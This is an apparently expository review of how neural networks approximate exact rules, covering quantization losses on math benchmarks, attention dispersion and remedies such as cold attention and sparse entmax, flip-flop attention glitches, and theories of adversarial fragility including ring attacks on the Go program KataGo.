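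On GSM8K alone, the losses can be larger. According to *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B solved 56.8% of the problems at 16 bits, 51.3% at 4 bits, 10.2% at 3 and 1.0% at 2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its accuracy at the same precisions fell from 63.4% to 61.4%, 49.1% and 24.2%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU. The 3-bit model kept 63% of the 16-bit model's margin over guessing, compared with 18% of its accuracy on GSM8K.

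Half a bit per weight can make a large difference in this range. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports results for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, rounded by a method that allows such half steps. The model solved 3.9% of GSM8K at 2 bits and 24.6% at 2.5 bits. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, the same change raised its accuracy only from 58.8% to 66.3%.

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. With the weights, activations and stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits, scores fell by less than one point on average under the best method for each model, even at 1.5 billion weights. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits lowered the score of the 1.5-billion-weight model by 1.4 points and that of the 32-billion-weight model by 0.8. At 3 bits, the smaller model lost more than 10 points and the larger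 one about 3.

### Does rounding hurt arithmetic in particular?

Li and colleagues rounded four Qwen2.5 models to 4 bits with two methods. On average, the models lost 30% of their accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 13% on GSM8K, but only 4% to 5% on five general benchmarks. They conclude that rounding harms mathematical reasoning disproportionately.

Most of that difference comes from the smallest models. The model with half a billion weights lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on MATH, while the one with 7 billion lost about 4%. The newer Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights lost at most 2.3 points on MATH. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits changed the MATH score of every model in the main experiment by less than half a point.

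Guessing also hides some of the accuracy lost to rounding on the general benchmarks. With GPTQ, the smallest model's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 39.4% to 36.5%, a relative loss of 7.5%. But each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model lost 20% of its advantage over guessing. Its relative loss on GSM8K was 39%, still about twice as much.

The remaining gap may have more to do with the number of steps than with arithmetic. Suppose rounding raises the chance of a mistake in each step from 1% to 2%, and one mistake ruins the answer. Accuracy then falls from 92% to 85% on problems with 8 steps, and from 86% to 74% on problems with 15. Most questions in the general benchmarks require only a choice between given options. Liu and colleagues found larger losses on harder math problems. When they rounded everything to 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost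 4.2 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 1.4 on a selection from MATH and none on GSM8K. But the AIME set has only 120 problems, so a loss of 4.2 points means five more wrong answers, and the model's answers vary somewhat from run to run.

Li and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each wrong solution. Five language models classified the mistakes, and people decided the disputed cases. In one example, a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value of c for which a circle has radius 1. It correctly reached an equation with −34 + c on the left, but then set this equal to 1 instead of −1, so it answered 35 instead of 33. In another, it listed every third day of February but left out the 27th.

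For Llama-3.1-8B, slips in calculation or algebra made up 14% of first mistakes before rounding and 26% of those that rounding with AWQ introduced. Li and colleagues take this kind of shift as a sign that rounding mainly impairs arithmetic and the execution of procedures, citing in support a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues on numerical precision and mathematical reasoning. However, misunderstandings of the problem were still the most common first mistake, at 55%. The 14% also comes from problems that the original model got wrong, whereas the 26% comes only from problems it got right. The latter are probably easier, and slips may make up a larger share of mistakes on easy problems anyway.

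Brief retraining can restore some of the lost ability. Li and colleagues trained the rounded models for a few minutes on as few as 332 corrected solutions. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights rose from 29.0% to 38.4% on a selection of problems from MATH, close to its 39.0% before rounding. The half-billion-weight model rose only from 8.2% to 9.4%, compared with 16.6% before rounding. The 7-billion-weight model ended up four points above its score before rounding, so part of the gain comes from the extra training, which the unrounded models didn't get.

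None of these benchmarks consists of bare sums, so they can't separate the effect of rounding on carrying digits from its effect on reading the question or planning the solution.

### Counting with too few digits

Rounding activations can destroy information that even exact weights could not recover. Suppose an attention head counts by averaging over 1,000 positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. The average is 0.999 if 999 of them are ones, and 1 if all of them are.

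Liu and colleagues ran their unrounded models in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Its values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and the next layer receives the same input for counts of 999 and 1,000. The 501 possible counts from 500 to 1,000 map to only 129 values. An 8-bit activation can take at most 256 values across its whole range.

So a model can be too imprecise for a discrete task before anyone quantizes it. It can avoid the problem by storing a count in several parts, as Llama-3.1-8B does for sums with circles of different periods. Each part then needs only moderate precision.

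### Modular addition with weights of −1 and 1

Severely restricting a network's weights doesn't necessarily make its calculation discrete. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) repeated the experiment by Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113. Most layers of one network could use only the weights −1 and 1, and most layers of another could use only −1, 0 and 1. Li expected that discrete weights might lead to a discrete algorithm that people could read more easily.

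Both networks learned to add and showed the same periodic patterns as the network with ordinary weights, with a few prominent frequencies. The patterns were noisier, which made the networks harder to interpret. The test loss settled at around 0.01 for the first network and 0.03 for the second, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the ordinary network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. A wrong answer contributes at least 0.69 to the loss, because the right answer then has a probability of at most one-half. So at most about 1.4% of the first network's test answers were wrong, and at most about 4.3% of the second's.

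Li trained the networks with the restriction in place instead of rounding them afterwards. This avoids the discretization gap, which is the accuracy a network loses when it is trained with continuous values and then converted to discrete ones. The first and last layers also kept ordinary weights, because training failed without them. The first layer turns numbers into internal values and the last turns internal values into scores, so both could hold precise waves even though the layers between them could not. It is also unclear exactly which algorithm the networks used, since more than one method of modular addition produces periodic patterns.

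### Do approximate solutions break sooner?

Lowering a network's precision can be a misleading test of whether it has learned a rule exactly, because an approximate solution can tolerate rounding better than an exact one. In the comparison example, an approximate unit that uses only the first four bits of each number, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, is wrong on 15 of every 512 random pairs. Rounding to 4-bit precision changes its weights to 7, 4, 2 and 1 steps, and rounding the exact solution produces the same unit. Rounding adds 2 mistakes per 512 pairs to the approximate unit and 17 to the exact one.

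Adding by angles also tolerates rounding better than the exact comparison unit does. In an ideal network with five equally strong waves modulo 113, each score has ten inputs, a cosine and a sine for every wave. The output weights lie between −1 and 1, so 4-bit rounding changes each weight by at most 1/14 and each score by at most 10/14, or about 0.71. The scores could be off by 1.2 without changing an answer, so the network is still correct on every pair, even though none of its signals are two-valued.

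Tolerance of rounding is some evidence that a network is simple. If a network with a million weights works with 4 bits per weight, about four million bits are enough to describe it, and MDL training tries to reduce this description length. But a network with a short description doesn't necessarily tolerate rounding. The comparison unit's weights can also be stored in 4 bits each, yet the unit fails when they are rounded to a uniform grid.

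A direct test would train several networks of the same size on one known rule, some until they follow it exactly and others until they nearly do, then round all their weights in the same way and check every possible input. The studies of language models can't replace this test, because they measure average accuracy on tasks where nobody knows whether the unrounded model was following a rule.

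## Why does accuracy fall as inputs grow?

A longer input usually contains more items to choose from, with smaller differences between the best ones, and takes more steps to process. A network trained on short inputs can fail on longer ones because of inaccuracies too small to matter in training. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes three such failures in networks that use attention: dispersion, resolution and carried error.

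### Attention spreads over too many items

An attention head gives every item in its input a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. If the scores are e₁ to eₙ, item i gets the weight

exp(eᵢ/θ) / (exp(e₁/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ))

The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the items' contents. The temperature θ is usually 1. Lowering it concentrates the weight on the items with the highest scores.

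Suppose the head has to pick out one item whose score is D higher than each of the other n − 1 scores. At θ = 1, its weight is

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−D))

Each of the other items adds e^(−D) to the denominator, so their total grows with the number of items. With a lead of D = 5, the right item has a weight of 0.91 among 16 items, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.035 among 4,096. To keep half of the weight among n items, it needs a lead of ln(n − 1), which is 2.7 for 16 items and 8.3 for 4,096. Training on at most 16 items does little to widen a lead of 5, because the right item already has most of the weight and the slope of the loss is nearly zero.

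Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this dispersion is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their lemma assumes a fixed temperature above zero and scores that stay between two constants, m and M, however many items there are. The numerator is then at most e^(M/θ) and the denominator at least n·e^(m/θ), so no weight can exceed

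(1/n)·e^((M − m)/θ)

If attention scores stay within a bounded range, every attention weight falls toward zero as the number of items n grows, including the weight on the right item. A theorem extends this to transformers that read tokens from a finite vocabulary, consist of continuous layers and attend to the whole input. Scores in such a network stay within a bounded range even in the deepest layers, so every attention head eventually disperses its weight across the input.

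How soon that happens depends on the spread of the scores, M − m. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma language models a file of about 4,000 tokens of code and found average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8 per head. With a spread of 5.7, no token can have more than a tenth of the weight once the input has about 3,000 tokens. But one head in the larger model had a spread of 32.7, the widest in that model, and for that head the same bound applies only beyond 10¹⁵ tokens. The theorem therefore places little limit on the sharpest heads at practical lengths.

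A smaller experiment used a network with a single attention head, trained on sets of up to 16 items. Each item had a priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to output the class of the item with the highest priority. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16 items, 81.3% of sets of 256, 53.8% of sets of 1,024 and 22.6% of sets of 4,096. At 16,384 items its accuracy was 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

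These figures don't show how much of the fall comes from dispersion. To isolate its effect, Mohsenvand set a layer's weights by hand for the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each attribute, such as color or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The layer had to decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a given card, so it scored every pair, which meant 28 pairs for 8 cards and 66,066 for 364. At the temperature that worked best for 8 cards, the layer made mistakes from 48 cards on, even though the hand-set weights made the scores correct.

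Trained layers dispersed too. Six layers trained on 8-card tables averaged 72.0% accuracy on 364-card tables. Multiplying their scores by 8, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by 8, raised this to 99.7%. A hard maximum, which uses only the highest-scoring pairs and corresponds to a temperature of zero, gave 99.8%.

### Scores too coarse to rank close items

A hard maximum helps only if the right item has the highest score. When Mohsenvand repeated the experiment with priorities and classes, the trained networks often gave another item the highest score. The score correctly rose with priority, but it also depended slightly on the item's class. These class offsets were equivalent to about 0.2% to 0.6% of the priority range.

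If priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap between the two highest of n items is 1/(n + 1) on average. For 16 items that is 0.059, so an offset of 0.003 rarely changes which item wins. For 4,096 items it is 0.00024, less than a tenth of the offset, so the network often picks an item because of its class. Similarly, the unit that ignores the last bit when comparing two numbers fails only when the numbers are very close.

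On sets of 4,096 items, these networks were right 17.6% of the time with softmax and 36.3% with a hard maximum. The offsets alone predicted the hard-maximum figure to within half a percentage point. Lowering the temperature can't fix the errors that remain with a hard maximum, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Veličković and colleagues warn that setting the temperature of a trained transformer to zero can reduce its accuracy. Sharp attention requires large weights, which make a network more likely to overfit and to give the wrong item the highest score.

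### Errors that grow from step to step

Some networks apply the same layers repeatedly, using each round's output as the next round's input. An error in one round can then grow in later rounds, as in the chain of weak AND gates.

Mohsenvand found that networks trained on depth-first search separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly when the search went deeper than in training. Depth-first search explores a graph by following each path as far as possible before turning back, and the network must identify each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. At depths that occurred in training, the right parent's score was about 15 higher than the best wrong one. At greater depths, this lead fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, where a negative lead means a wrong answer. Three such networks got 97%, 76% and 88% of parents right on graphs of 64 nodes. A version that kept only bits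 between rounds, and received the nodes' positions only through comparisons, got all of them right.

Researchers had found a similar problem and a similar remedy in the early 1990s. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found that their recurrent networks became unstable on long strings, and stabilized them by rounding the state to fixed levels before feeding it back. This made the states isolated points, so small errors disappeared at every step. Rounding has no useful slope for gradient descent, so they used the slope of a sigmoid instead. Mohsenvand uses essentially the same substitution to train hard tests.

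Random tests can miss a network's failures on long inputs. One example is the Neural GPU, which repeatedly applies the same local operation to a grid of values. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained it to add binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on much longer random numbers. But in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that it failed on sums with long carries.

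Such sums almost never come up at random. A carry starts where both numbers have a 1 and continues for as long as exactly one of them does. Only about one in 2,100 random sums of 2,000-bit numbers has a carry that passes through 20 or more positions beyond the one where it starts. Adding 1 to a number made entirely of ones sends a carry through every position. We can't tell from the failures alone whether the carry faded along the way or the network had never learned to pass one further than its training examples required.

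### The same weights, read softly and read hard

Mohsenvand also built a network for the priority task that applies a learned test to count how many other items have a higher priority than each item. It selects the item whose count is zero. In the soft version, the test is a sigmoid, so each comparison adds a number between 0 and 1 to the count, and a softmax then favors the item with the lowest count.

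This version was trained ten times, from different random starting weights, on sets of 5 to 16 items. At 4,096 items it was right on 42% of sets. Mohsenvand then kept the trained weights but made every test give exactly 0 or 1 and had the network pick the lowest count outright. With these changes, each of the ten networks was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size up to 16,384 items.

The soft version failed because its test results depended slightly on class. The average amount a rival added to an item's count differed between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027. With 15 rivals, this changes the count by at most 0.04, but with 4,095 rivals it changes the count by 5 to 11, while the counts of the best two items differ by only 1. Hard tests remove these small differences before they add up.

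So a trained network can contain an exact rule even if its ordinary output is mostly wrong. Mohsenvand describes this network as having learned the right comparisons, but its input already included an exact bit for every pair of items, indicating which had the higher priority. The network only had to learn to count these bits and ignore the classes. The ordinary softmax network had to represent priority in its own scores, and a hard maximum raised its accuracy to only 36.3%.

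### A layer that passes on only comparisons

Mohsenvand used these findings to develop cold attention, a layer that combines hard tests, exact comparisons and a state made of bits. It keeps a separate state for every ordered pair of items. To update the state of the pair (i, j), it counts the items k for which (i, k) passes one learned test and (k, j) passes another. On a road map, for example, it could count the towns k that have a road from i and a road to j.

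The layer compares these counts two at a time and passes on only two bits per comparison, which record whether the first count is larger and whether the two are equal. Numbers in the input, such as priorities, are also used only in comparisons. The layer runs repeatedly, rebuilding its state each time from the original input and the bits, so no rounding error carries over.

With hard tests throughout training, the rival-counting network was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten runs. Its only errors were on sets whose two highest priorities were identical in computer arithmetic.

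Cold attention also learned to decide 2-SAT problems, which ask whether a list of conditions of the form "A or B" can all be true at once. Mohsenvand tested three networks, trained on at most 16 variables, on problems with 500, and together they got only one wrong. The hardest of these problems contain a contradiction that takes 256 to 511 steps of deduction to find, compared with at most 16 in training. An earlier network, trained with a higher learning rate and more rounds than it needed, learned a rule that reaches only about 24 to 31 steps. It scored 55% at 500 variables, where guessing gives 50%, so hard tests don't guarantee that training finds the right rule.

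On CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms, networks train on at most 16 items and are tested on 64. Cold attention answered every test input correctly in every run for 9 of the 12 algorithms whose answers depend only on comparisons between numbers. A mixed version, which still carries real numbers from round to round, averaged 97.04% over all thirty algorithms. FloydNet, the best published competitor, averaged 96.64%, partly with training on the algorithms' intermediate steps. Choosing a version of the layer for each algorithm raised cold attention's average to 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of these choices after seeing results. With the choices originally planned, the average was 94.77%.

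For one task, there is a proof as well as test results. A language model reads sentences about who is whose parent, and the layer learns to chain these statements. Each trained layer is equivalent to a finite table here, and if the table passes two finite checks, the layer answers correctly for any number of statements. The layers from all 23 training runs that learned the task passed both checks. The proofs assume that the language model reads the sentences correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor.

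The layer's computation grows with the cube of the number of items. For 1,000 items, each channel checks a billion combinations of i, j and k in every round, whereas ordinary attention scores a million pairs. The number of rounds needed for depth-first search also grows with the input, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The layer can't learn some rules however long it trains. Without information about positions, it can't decide whether a system of parity equations, each with three variables, has a solution. When tested on matched pairs of systems, one solvable and one not, it gave the same answer for both, as the theory predicts. It also can't carry a running count from round to round, which string matching requires, and a version that only compares numbers can't multiply two coordinates to tell whether two line segments cross.

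All of this comes from a recent preprint by a single author, Mohsenvand, who states that AI systems produced the code, the proofs and drafts of the text. Its softmax networks were meant to reproduce the results of Veličković and colleagues but scored up to 18.5 points lower. Mohsenvand has released the code and trained models, but nobody seems to have independently replicated the work yet.

### Sharper softmax and sparse attention

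Milder repairs keep ordinary attention and change only how it turns scores into weights. One multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with log n, which lowers the temperature as the input gets longer. If an item's lead is 5 in a set of 16 and grows in proportion to ln n, it reaches 15 at 4,096 items, because ln 4,096 is three times ln 16. The item's weight is then 0.999 instead of 0.035. In the SET layer with weights set by hand, this kind of scaling removed all the errors up to 364 cards.

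Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature when a head's weights look too spread out. On the priority task, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 22.6% to 24.9% at 4,096. They call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

Another repair gives irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with α-entmax, which gives item i the weight

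max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Here zᵢ is the item's score and τ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. They use α = 1.5. In the example where one item leads all the others equally, a lead of 2 then gives it all the weight, however many others there are. With a lead of 1, it keeps a weight of 0.26 among 4,096 items, whereas softmax gives it 0.0007. More generally, adding an item with a low enough score leaves all the other weights unchanged, which can't happen with softmax.

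Plain entmax can also ignore too much, because the range of the scores tends to widen as more items arrive. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, where each head computes β and γ from the input. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and measured how often the entire output was correct on longer ones, in percent:

| Task | Length relative to training | Softmax | Softmax with log n scaling | Entmax | Entmax with adaptive scaling |
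|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up stored values | 256 times | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Looking up stored values | 1,024 times | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reversing a sequence | 4 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Reversing a sequence | 8 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.7 |
| Sorting | 4 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Sorting | 8 times | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adaptive entmax doesn't always perform best. When copying sequences 64 times as long as those in training, it scored 86.6%, while softmax with log n scaling scored 95.8%. On the priority task with 4,096 items, it got more than 60% right, which is much better than softmax but still far from exact. Like a lower temperature, entmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't correct scores that rank close items wrongly.

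The benefit carries over to ordinary text, at least for simple retrieval. Language models with 420 million weights, trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, were tested on finding a passkey hidden in texts of about 16,000 tokens. Models with adaptive entmax found it in 97.4% of texts, compared with 0.8% for softmax and 75.2% for softmax with log n scaling. In a harder version of the task with about 8,000 tokens, the best result was 25.4%.

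### Rare errors in remembering one bit

Transformers can also fail when the input stays the same length but the relevant item is unusually far back. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using strings of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" does nothing, and the bit after "read" must match the last one stored. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the next bit must be 1.

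All the strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. In the training strings, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and 10% were "write". The tests used sparse strings, with 98% "ignore", and dense ones, with 10%. In the middle of a training string, the chance that the previous 100 instructions contain no "write" is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, compared with 37% in a sparse string.

The transformers seemed perfect on new strings like those in training, but made scattered errors on both sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied widely between training runs, and even between points in the same run. A single-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many examples made no errors in any of 100 runs.

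By contrast, the LSTM miscounts long strings of a's and b's. The difference probably arises because a single bit needs only two stable levels, which saturated units can hold indefinitely, while a count must take many values and nothing corrects it when it drifts.

Dispersion can explain errors on sparse strings, where many ignored bits draw attention away from the one that matters, but not all the errors on dense ones. Liu and colleagues show that in a simplified transformer even a hard maximum can pick the wrong "write", unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. When they trained with a penalty that sharpens attention, errors became about ten times rarer but didn't disappear. Some of the sharpened heads put nearly all their weight on the wrong "write".

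The researchers trained 10,625 transformers with many settings. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best, but only 6 of 25 runs trained this way had no detected errors. Each test covered a little over 300,000 predictions, so a network that makes one error per 100,000 predictions on average would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

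## Are adversarial examples a sign of the same approximation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. If the inputs are strings of symbols, any such example proves that the network has not learned the rule exactly. When inputs are continuous, like the brightness values in an image, a network can be easy to fool even if it follows its rule on every well-formed input. For one kind of clustered data, researchers have proved that gradient descent produces fragile networks although robust ones exist. It is unclear how much of the fragility of real image classifiers this explains.

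### Flipping a bit and moving off a corner

The valid inputs of a Boolean function of n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Flipping a bit moves the input to another corner, where the right answer may be different. For parity, the right answer always changes, so a network should change its answer after every flip. An attacker restricted to the corners must find one where the network disagrees with the rule, and no such corner exists if the network computes the rule exactly.

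Between the corners, where the rule defines no answer, the natural convention is that an input very close to a corner should get that corner's answer. We can measure a perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A threshold unit's weighted sum changes fastest in the direction of its weights, so the shortest perturbation that flips an answer has the length

margin / length of the weight vector

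For an AND gate with weights of 1, the distance from the nearest corner to the decision boundary is 0.5/√2, or 0.35. For the exact unit that compares two 8-bit numbers, it is 0.5/209, or 0.0024. A unit that ignores the last bit of both numbers needs weights no larger than 64, which raises the distance to 0.0048. Flipping the approximate unit's output therefore takes a change twice as large as flipping the exact unit's, so sensitivity to small changes away from the corners is not a sign that a unit has only approximated its rule.

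This kind of fragility is easy to remove by rounding every input to 0 or 1 before the first unit, which cancels any perturbation that moves each bit by less than 0.5. The same fix isn't available for images, which have no comparable set of points to round to.

### Two networks with the same answers

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that trained networks can be fragile even when a robust network exists for the same task. The proof covers a simple case, in which networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units are trained on points in d dimensions that have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other.

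Two hand-built networks illustrate the problem. Their inputs have d = 10,000 positions, and example i has the value 100 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The first 5,000 examples have the label +1 and the others −1. Each network has one hidden unit per example, which reads only that example's position. Each network adds the outputs of the units for +1 examples and subtracts those of the units for −1 examples.

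| | Weight | Bias | Output of the example's own unit | Weighted sum, with bias, in every other unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.02 | −1 | 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Second network | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0 |

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every example. To flip the second network's answer on a +1 example, an attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 positions that belong to −1 examples. The unit for each of those positions then outputs 0.0004, which adds up to 2, so the network outputs 1 − 2 = −1. The perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000 = 2.83, compared with 100 for the input. In the first network, the inputs to the same units stay well below zero, so the units output zero. No perturbation shorter than 50 can flip that network's answer on any example.

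Training favors solutions like the second network because they produce the same outputs with smaller weights. For a single linear unit, a wide margin also keeps small perturbations from changing how the training examples are classified. In a network with a hidden layer, maximizing the margin means finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1, and those weights can make the network more vulnerable to small perturbations.

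Vardi and colleagues proved that, when both labels are common, gradient flow heads toward a non-robust network once it classifies all m training examples correctly. For inputs of dimension d, a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) can fool this network. The same perturbation, either added or subtracted, works on every example, whatever the network's width or starting weights. A robust network for the same data withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d.

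The theorem covers only perturbations of training examples, and only small training sets (roughly √d examples if the points are random). In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, a single short perturbation still flipped the networks' answers on at least 92% of them. The labels were random, so the networks were fragile even though they had no rule to approximate.

This fragility also differs from that of the weak AND gates, which larger weights would fix. Multiplying all the weights and biases of these ReLU networks by the same positive factor leaves every answer unchanged. More training doesn't help either, because the theorem describes the direction the weights approach as training continues indefinitely.

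### Averages in place of clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and larger training sets. The data come from a Gaussian mixture, so each point is one of k cluster centers plus Gaussian noise. The centers have length √d and are nearly at right angles, and all points in a cluster share a label. A network with one hidden unit per cluster can classify almost all points correctly, and changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. Gradient flow leads to networks that are just as accurate on new points, but a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/k) changes their answers. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is more robust.

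Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that a trained ReLU network adds up an input's scores for all the positive clusters, does the same for the negative ones, and compares the two sums. An input's score for a cluster is its component along that cluster's center, after the data is rescaled so that the centers have length 1. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 for each label. An input at a positive center has a score of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the others, so the sums are 1 and 0. Lowering each of the 50 positive scores by 0.01 and raising each of the 50 negative scores by 0.01 brings both sums to 0.5. This perturbation has length 0.1, and a slightly larger one in the same direction flips the answer.

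With K clusters, the trained network's critical perturbation length is 1/√K, while the best possible classifier, which gives the label of the nearest center, withstands perturbations up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centers. The trained network fails for much the same reason as dispersed attention, where many small contributions together outweigh a large one.

Min and Vidal's remedy is a polynomial ReLU, which in effect raises each unit's output to a power p. With p = 3 and one unit per cluster, the perturbed input gets 0.99³ = 0.97 from its own cluster and only 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005 from all the negative clusters together. They proved these robustness figures for classifiers they constructed and conjectured that training would find them. In their experiments with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, training did find such classifiers.

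Two later papers prove much of the conjecture. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that with ordinary ReLU units, gradient descent reaches the averaging solution after a finite number of steps. The proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, though the paper also reports averaging with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that with p above 2, gradient flow finds a nearly optimal robust classifier. This proof assumes tight clusters, small starting weights and squared error instead of cross-entropy. In Min and Vidal's experiment with 20 clusters, neither a deeper ReLU network nor one with tanh units became robust, so the choice of activation matters.

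More detailed labels can have the same effect as a different activation. Li and colleagues proved that a ReLU network trained to predict the cluster, not just the class, learns each center separately and becomes robust. In their experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), networks trained on all ten categories withstood perturbations better than networks trained with those categories merged into two, even when both were tested on the same two-way classification.

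Two papers use the cluster model for other purposes. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, look for such clusters in the internal values of pretrained networks, as a basis for robustness guarantees. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer trained on clustered data with a loss that already includes the worst perturbation of each input, so it isn't evidence about whether ordinary training causes fragility.

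### The ring of stones

The board game Go is closer to the discrete rules of logic and arithmetic, because an attacker can use only legal positions. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, whatever the group's shape. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a search through possible continuations with a network trained largely on the program's games against itself. Search is measured in visits, and 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

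*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained to beat KataGo. It wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring, because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although its play is otherwise weak. Human experts can carry out the attack too.

KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. Against a network from May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games at one visit and none of 400 at 600 visits. But after further training, the attacker beat the updated networks too.

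Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The table shows how newly trained ring attackers did against these two defenses:

| Defended network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
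| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended network. The remaining defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but ring attacks also beat the transformer. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a ring.

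The defended networks handled the rings they had trained on but not variants that look much the same to a person. This suggests they had learned a collection of cases rather than a general way to tell whether a ring is in danger. The rule of capture is simple, but judging whether a group will survive requires looking ahead, so the network has to approximate that judgment. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions. Neither study determined what the network computes when it evaluates a group, and neither covered Go programs released after May 2024.

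### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data that predict an image's label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses them along with the patterns people notice. On this account, a network fooled by adversarial examples may have learned from its data very well, and its mistakes don't come from an imprecise approximation of the right rule.

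*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarizes two experiments. In the first, researchers trained networks only on adversarial images, such as a photograph of a dog altered slightly until some network takes it for a cat, and then labeled "cat". A person would say the label is wrong, but networks trained on such images did well on new, unaltered photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. In the second experiment, researchers removed such patterns, called non-robust features, from the training images. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

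This explanation applies less well to discrete rules, because a bit that is exactly 0 or 1 can't carry a faint pattern. The closest equivalent is a shortcut, such as guessing the answer to a logic problem from the number of rules it lists.

### What could tell the explanations apart?

In the cluster data, both explanations are partly right. The comparison of sums that a ReLU network learns is a non-robust feature, since it predicts the label almost perfectly but a small perturbation reverses it. The data also contain the separate clusters, which predict the label just as well and are much harder to disturb, but training on two labels leads the network to learn the comparison instead.

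A perturbation designed for one network often fools others. Both explanations predict this, so it doesn't help to decide between them. Ilyas and colleagues would say that the networks learned the same features from the data, while Frei and colleagues proved that, in their setting, one perturbation fools every network that gradient flow can approach.

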